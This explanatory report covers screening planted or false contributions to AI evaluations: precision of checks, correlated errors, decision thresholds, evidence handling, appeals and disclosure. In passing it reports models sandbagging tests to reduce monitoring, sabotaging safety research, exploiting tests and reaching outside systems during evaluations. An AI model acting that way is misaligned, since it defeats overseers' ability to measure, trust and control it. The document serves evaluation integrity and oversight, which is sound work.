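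Anthropic has since published an *Alignment Risk Update* for Mythos Preview (April 2026) and a broader *Risk Report* (August 2026). The August report calls severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely", but lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes the related worry that a model could deliberately underperform on a test to improve its chances of being deployed or to reduce monitoring.

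METR also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight and say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. They could therefore check the report's reasoning but not the tests behind it.

### Reading the work and repeating it

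An owner should still read a model's work, because Bowman caught two of the three saboteurs that way. But *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that auditors with complete research records mostly could not tell sabotaged work from honest work, so any result that would change a decision also needs repeating.

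The second model should come from a different family, so it is less likely to share the first one's faults. METR recommends using several different models for important reviews and having people verify their judgements. At OpenAI, a project that had been stuck for days with Astra moved quickly after the researchers switched models. The second model should also start from the original questions, without the first model's notes or unfinished work, because AISI's continuation test shows that it might carry on with whatever it inherits.

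Suppose one model writes 200 reference answers, and model A scores six points higher than model B when graded against them. A model from another family answers the same questions from scratch and disagrees on 24. Experts decide the correct answers to those 24 and also check a random 30 of the other 176, in case both models made the same mistakes. The random check has about a 97% chance of finding at least one false answer if 10% of the agreed answers are false, but less than a 50% chance if only 2% are.

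Suppose the experts find eight false answers among the 24, each of which gave A a mark that B should have had. Each correction moves the gap one point toward B, so A's six-point lead becomes a two-point lead for B. To decide whether to use the first model again, the owner can give it a new batch with different stakes and see whether its mistakes still help A.

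## Deciding what to do with a flagged contribution

A flag from any check is a reason to look more closely, but most flags may fall on honest work. Suppose 100 of 10,000 contributions are planted, and a check has 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. It flags 80 planted contributions and 495 honest ones, so only 80 of its 575 flags, or 14%, are right. The general formula for the share of flags that are right, which statisticians call precision, is

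πs / (πs + (1 − π)f),

where π is the base rate, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate.

Even a much better check has this problem. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 90% of synthetic media and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. If 1% of the items are synthetic, only about 48% of the items it flags are synthetic.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested tools that look for made-up references in scientific papers. They consider a 2% rate of false references realistic for a conference. At that rate, about 16% of the flags from the best independent tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would be right. That tool caught fewer than half of the false references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of them, but only about 10% of its flags would be right at the 2% rate.

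A second check helps if the owner acts only when both checks flag the same contribution. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and their mistakes are independent, both will flag 64 planted contributions and about 25 honest ones, so 72% of the double flags are right. However, the owner misses 36 planted contributions instead of 20. Acting on a flag from either check would catch 96 planted contributions, but it would also catch 965 honest ones, and only 9% of the flags would be right.

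Some of the tools that Kim and colleagues tested behaved much like the "either" rule. When GPT-5.1 could search several databases, it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. It caught 97% of false references, up from 84%, but wrongly flagged 48% of real ones, up from 41%. A two-stage design, in which a lookup program settled the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones to a model, did much better. It caught 99% of false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of real ones. The researchers had developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat these results as an upper bound on performance. Even so, at a base rate of 2%, only about 35% of the design's flags would be right.

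The calculation also depends on a base rate that nobody knows.

| Share of contributions planted | Precision of one check | Precision of two independent checks that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 20% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% |
| 5% | 46% | 93% |

The owner can estimate the base rate by subtracting f from the share of contributions flagged and dividing the result by s − f. In the example, the check flags 5.75% of contributions, so the estimate is 0.75 / 75, or 1%. But if the check's real false-positive rate is 5.5% instead of 5%, the estimate falls to 0.3%. An owner would need to know the false-positive rate very precisely to learn much this way.

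### When two checks rely on the same signal

The 72% figure assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. The mistakes of blind re-answering and item discrimination are usually related, because both checks respond to a wrong reference answer. If an honest contributor gives a wrong answer by mistake, a second expert will dispute it and strong models will fail the item. Two flags are then strong evidence that the answer is wrong, but they add little evidence that anyone planted it.

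Medical researchers use a simple correction for tests that overlap, which *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* applies to a disease of sheep. For two checks with the same error rates, both will flag

s² + ρs(1 − s) of the planted contributions and f² + ρf(1 − f) of the honest ones,

where ρ is the correlation between the checks' results within each group.

| Correlation | Planted, with two flags | Honest, with two flags | Double flags that are right |
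|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| 0.2 | 67 | 119 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 72 | 260 | 22% |
| 1 | 80 | 495 | 14% |

Even a modest correlation between the checks halves the precision, almost entirely because more honest contributions get two flags. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) point out in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that a second check can even lower precision. If two checks always raised the same false alarms but caught planted contributions independently, requiring both to flag a contribution would lower precision from 14% to 11%.

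Their data show how strongly the errors of a repeated test can be correlated. Of 1,299 patients without bowel cancer, 63 tested positive twice on the same stool test. If the two results had been independent, about 11 would have.

Using models from different companies as the checks may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two replies and compared their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two checks with errors that correlated would reach a precision of only about 20% in the example. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open models was only 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate.

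*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar overlap among nine models from seven families on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Neither study asked models to find planted data, but an owner who uses models as checks should expect the same difficulty.

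*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* argues that tests are plausibly independent only if they are based on different biology, such as visible tissue damage and a genetic test. A comparable pair for an evaluation's owner would be a blind second answer and a check for payment details shared between accounts. The owner can measure how often both checks flag the same honest contribution by running them on 1,000 contributions known to be honest. Both would flag two or three of these if the checks were independent, and about 12 if their correlation were 0.2.

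### Setting a threshold for each action

How sure the owner needs to be depends on the harm that each mistake would do. The owner should act when the probability that a contribution is planted exceeds

harm of acting wrongly / (harm of acting wrongly + harm of wrongly not acting).

*Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains this with the example of a man deciding whether to have a biopsy. If he would have one when his risk of cancer is 20% or more, but not when it is lower, he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 1 / (1 + 4) is 20%.

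The harms in this table are invented, but they show how much the threshold can vary.

| Action | Harm of acting wrongly | Harm of wrongly not acting | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set an item aside for review | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Remove an item from the score | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Accuse a contributor | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| Dismiss a red-team report as false | 99 | 1 | 99% |

If 1% of contributions are planted, an item with one flag has a 14% chance of being planted, which is enough to set it aside but not to remove it. Two independent flags raise the chance to 72%, which is enough to remove the item but not to accuse anyone. A third independent flag would raise it to about 98%, but a third check that is independent of the other two will be hard to find.

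Removing an item usually does little harm because the owner can restore it. The harm is greater if the false alarms have something in common. For example, if they fall mostly on items in one dialect, the test may no longer measure how well models handle that dialect. Someone could also get a sound item removed by disputing it in bad faith, so a complaint shouldn't count as a flag until someone has examined it.

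A true safety finding may be the most harmful contribution to reject, because a dangerous model could then go into use. Two independent flags on a red-team report would still leave a 28% chance that it was honest. Rerunning the attack is usually the sensible response to a suspicious report, because it gives much better evidence than the tester's history or writing style.

### The response, in order

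Suppose the owner of the 200-item benchmark finds a false reference answer in one of the ten planted items. Before contacting the contributor or correcting anything, the owner should preserve the evidence, including the original submission, the edit log, the account's records, any messages, and the models' answers to the item. A saved hash lets others confirm later that the files haven't changed.

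A company that stores its evaluation runs can search them for faults long after the tests. According to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude had reached outside systems. A configuration error had left test machines connected to the live internet. Those six runs were about one in 23,500, far too few to find by checking a small sample.

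The owner then quarantines the item, so that it stays on file but doesn't count towards new scores. This is reversible and doesn't involve accusing anyone, so the owner can do it the same day.

Next, the owner examines everything else from the same source, including any linked accounts and contributions to other datasets. If half of this contributor's items are planted, 94% of the same check's flags on them will be right, compared with 14% in the general screening, where 1% of items were planted.

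The owner rescores the models with and without the suspect batch and reports both results. In the example, removing the ten items moves the lead from model B to model A. If the owner published only the result without the batch, readers couldn't tell how much it depended on the decision to exclude it, which might be wrong.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly recommends that, when a tested model cheats, readers should be able to see which successes the evaluator disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement. METR's first estimate of the length of task that GPT-5.4 could complete was roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after human reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting the tests.

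The owner also has to tell the people who relied on the old score. If the benchmark in the example measures a dangerous skill, removing the planted items raises model A's score above the developer's threshold, so the developer should now apply safeguards that it left out. The notice should identify the affected items, versions and dates but doesn't need to name the contributor.

Finally, the owner hears from the contributor before making any decision about them. The contributor should see the disputed items and have a chance to supply notes, sources and earlier drafts. Someone who was not involved in the original flag should make the decision, and a different person should hear any appeal.

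Appeals matter because even carefully built reference data contains mistakes. An audit of Kim and colleagues' benchmark reclassified 27 entries as real papers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of those as fabricated. Kim and colleagues call a flag "an accusation against a named author" and recommend using it only to prompt human review. The share of decisions overturned on appeal also gives the owner a rough indication of the false-positive rate, although some honest people won't appeal.

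### The data and the contributor's intent

To decide what to do with a flagged item, the data's owner only needs to know whether the result would be more accurate without it. A wrong reference answer needs correcting no matter who wrote it or why. Judging intent requires different evidence, such as a payment from a sponsor or a suspicious edit history.

Kim and colleagues' study shows that a flag can be useful as a correction but false as an accusation. If an author cites a real paper but gives the wrong conference, the flag helps correct the citation, but it doesn't mean the author invented the paper. When the researchers counted such flags as false accusations, the lookup program alone did better than the two-stage design.

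The direction of a contributor's faults is stronger evidence of intent than their number. Suppose a contributor supplies eight false answers, each of which gives a mark to either model A or model B. If honest mistakes were equally likely to help either model, the chance that all eight would help B is one in 256. But a contributor who secretly used B to draft the answers would tend to repeat B's mistakes, and so favour B without meaning to. Reviewers need to rule this out before they treat the faults as deliberate.

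That contributor would still have broken a rule, which is much easier to prove than a motive. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, took this approach with reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers who were also authors had violated the policy. ICML didn't have to show that any of them meant to distort a review.

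The conference also varied its response. According to *AI's latest casualty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ICML detected 506 reviewers who had broken the rule. It deleted every review by the 51 who had used a model for more than half of their reviews and removed those reviewers from the reviewer pool.

An evaluation's owner shouldn't discard sound items to punish their author, because that would make the test worse. The owner can stop accepting work from that person and still keep any items that independent experts have verified. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* says that papers can be rejected as a penalty "regardless of the merit of the submission". That may deter reviewers from breaking the rules, but an evaluation's owner shouldn't copy it.

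### What the owner must already have recorded

Most of this response requires records made before anyone suspected a problem. tianpan.co recommends recording each item's author, date, model version and guideline revision. The revision matters because a label that looks wrong today may have been correct under last year's guidelines. The owner also needs a list of the decisions that relied on each version of the test in order to know whom to tell.

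If an outside company runs the test, these records may belong to the supplier. A 2026 commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity trade publication, argues that buyers should be able to find out later whether a fault affected their own runs. It proposes three contract terms:

- **A dated record of every run.** This covers the version of the test environment, its actual network access, the settings of the model and its safeguards, and where the supplier keeps the evidence.
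- **Notice of faults in shared systems.** The supplier has to tell every customer whose runs passed through a faulty system, even if the fault came to light during another customer's test.
- **A right to have past runs checked.** The buyer can ask the supplier to compare its earlier runs with the faulty configuration and report the result.

The commentary responds to cases where models reached real systems during testing. Several customers of Irregular, a company that runs AI security tests, had disclosed what looked like separate incidents. Irregular later said the incidents all came from the same problem in one test scenario. A contract that required notice only of faults in a customer's own test might have left other affected customers uninformed.

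Those cases involved faulty test environments, not planted data, but the same terms would work for contributors. If a supplier removes someone for planting items in one client's benchmark, it should tell every other client who bought that person's work. The run record would need to include the dataset version and a code for each contributor, so that the supplier can trace contributors' work without revealing their names.

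A supplier's promise to search its records gives a buyer little protection if the supplier itself is dishonest, as Op4G was. The buyer is safer keeping its own copy of the records or leaving one with a third party.

### When the developer gains from rejecting a finding

The thresholds above apply when whoever decides weighs everyone's losses, which a developer about to release a model may not do. Suppose wrongly dismissing a report would do 99 units of harm in all, but only ten of them to the developer, and the delay from investigating a false report would also do the developer ten units of harm. If it counts only its own losses, the developer should dismiss the report once it seems more than 50% likely to be false, instead of 99%.

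Screening can also distort a test, just as planting does. Suppose a 200-item test has 20 doubtful items, of which ten help model A and ten help model B. If an owner who prefers A removes only the ten that B alone answered correctly, A gains about five points on B, even though each removal might be defensible on its own. Who makes these decisions can therefore matter as much as the test. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4, for example, fell by more than half after reviewers disqualified some successes.

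tianpan.co suggests giving one person or a small team explicit responsibility for the test's integrity, with a budget and the authority to halt releases. It observes that the data team typically runs the labelling, the machine-learning team runs the scoring and the product team decides whether to ship, so nobody has the job of questioning the result. This would help with neglect and honest error. But the person in charge still works for the company, and may find it hard to stop a release that the company badly wants.

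An outside panel is a stronger arrangement for findings that could delay a release, provided the developer can't dismiss its members and their pay doesn't depend on the verdict. The panel should fix its rules in advance and judge disputed items without knowing which model they help. The developer can still supply logs and technical explanations, since it often knows the system best. If it disagrees with the panel, it can publish its reasons beside the panel's. Other outsiders should re-examine a random sample of rejected findings, which doesn't appear to have been done in the DEF CON trial.

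It would be safer to treat a serious disputed finding as true until the panel has ruled. If the developer may release the model in the meantime, it gains by prolonging the dispute. A rival could exploit this rule by filing false reports to delay a release, so the panel should rerun the reported attack within days.

### How much of the screening method to publish

If a screening method is secret, outsiders can't find its errors and contributors can't tell whether it treats them fairly. But publishing every detail also helps attackers. If they know that a voting test flags 12 votes against the favourite, they can stop at 11. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note about training data, suggests that companies may need to restrict access to some details of their audits if testing against those audits gives attackers a strong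 advantage.

ICML warned reviewers beforehand that it could reject all their own submissions if they broke its policy on language models, but it didn't tell them how it would detect violations. The papers it sent them contained a watermark that a model could read but a human reader couldn't see. ICML needed to keep this method secret only until it had collected the reviews. Now that the method is public, other people can assess how reliable it was, but future reviewers will know to look for it.

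An evaluation's owner can make a similar division. The owner should publish the rules, penalties, general kinds of check and appeal process from the start. The owner should also publish the number of contributions flagged and removed, the number of successful appeals, and the checks' measured error rates. These figures would let readers notice a filter that removes too much honest work, while giving an attacker little help.

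The owner should keep the gold questions, the trusted sample and the exact thresholds private while they are in use. An outside reviewer can examine them under a confidentiality agreement and publish their judgement of whether they work. When the owner retires a check, publishing it in full lets researchers test it against the old data.

Keeping detection methods secret makes it harder to give a contributor a fair hearing, but the owner can usually explain the fault without revealing how the check found it. For example, if an answer is wrong, the owner can show the contributor the correct answer and its source. If the only evidence is a score from a secret detector, the contributor has nothing specific to respond to, and the owner doesn't have enough evidence to make an accusation.
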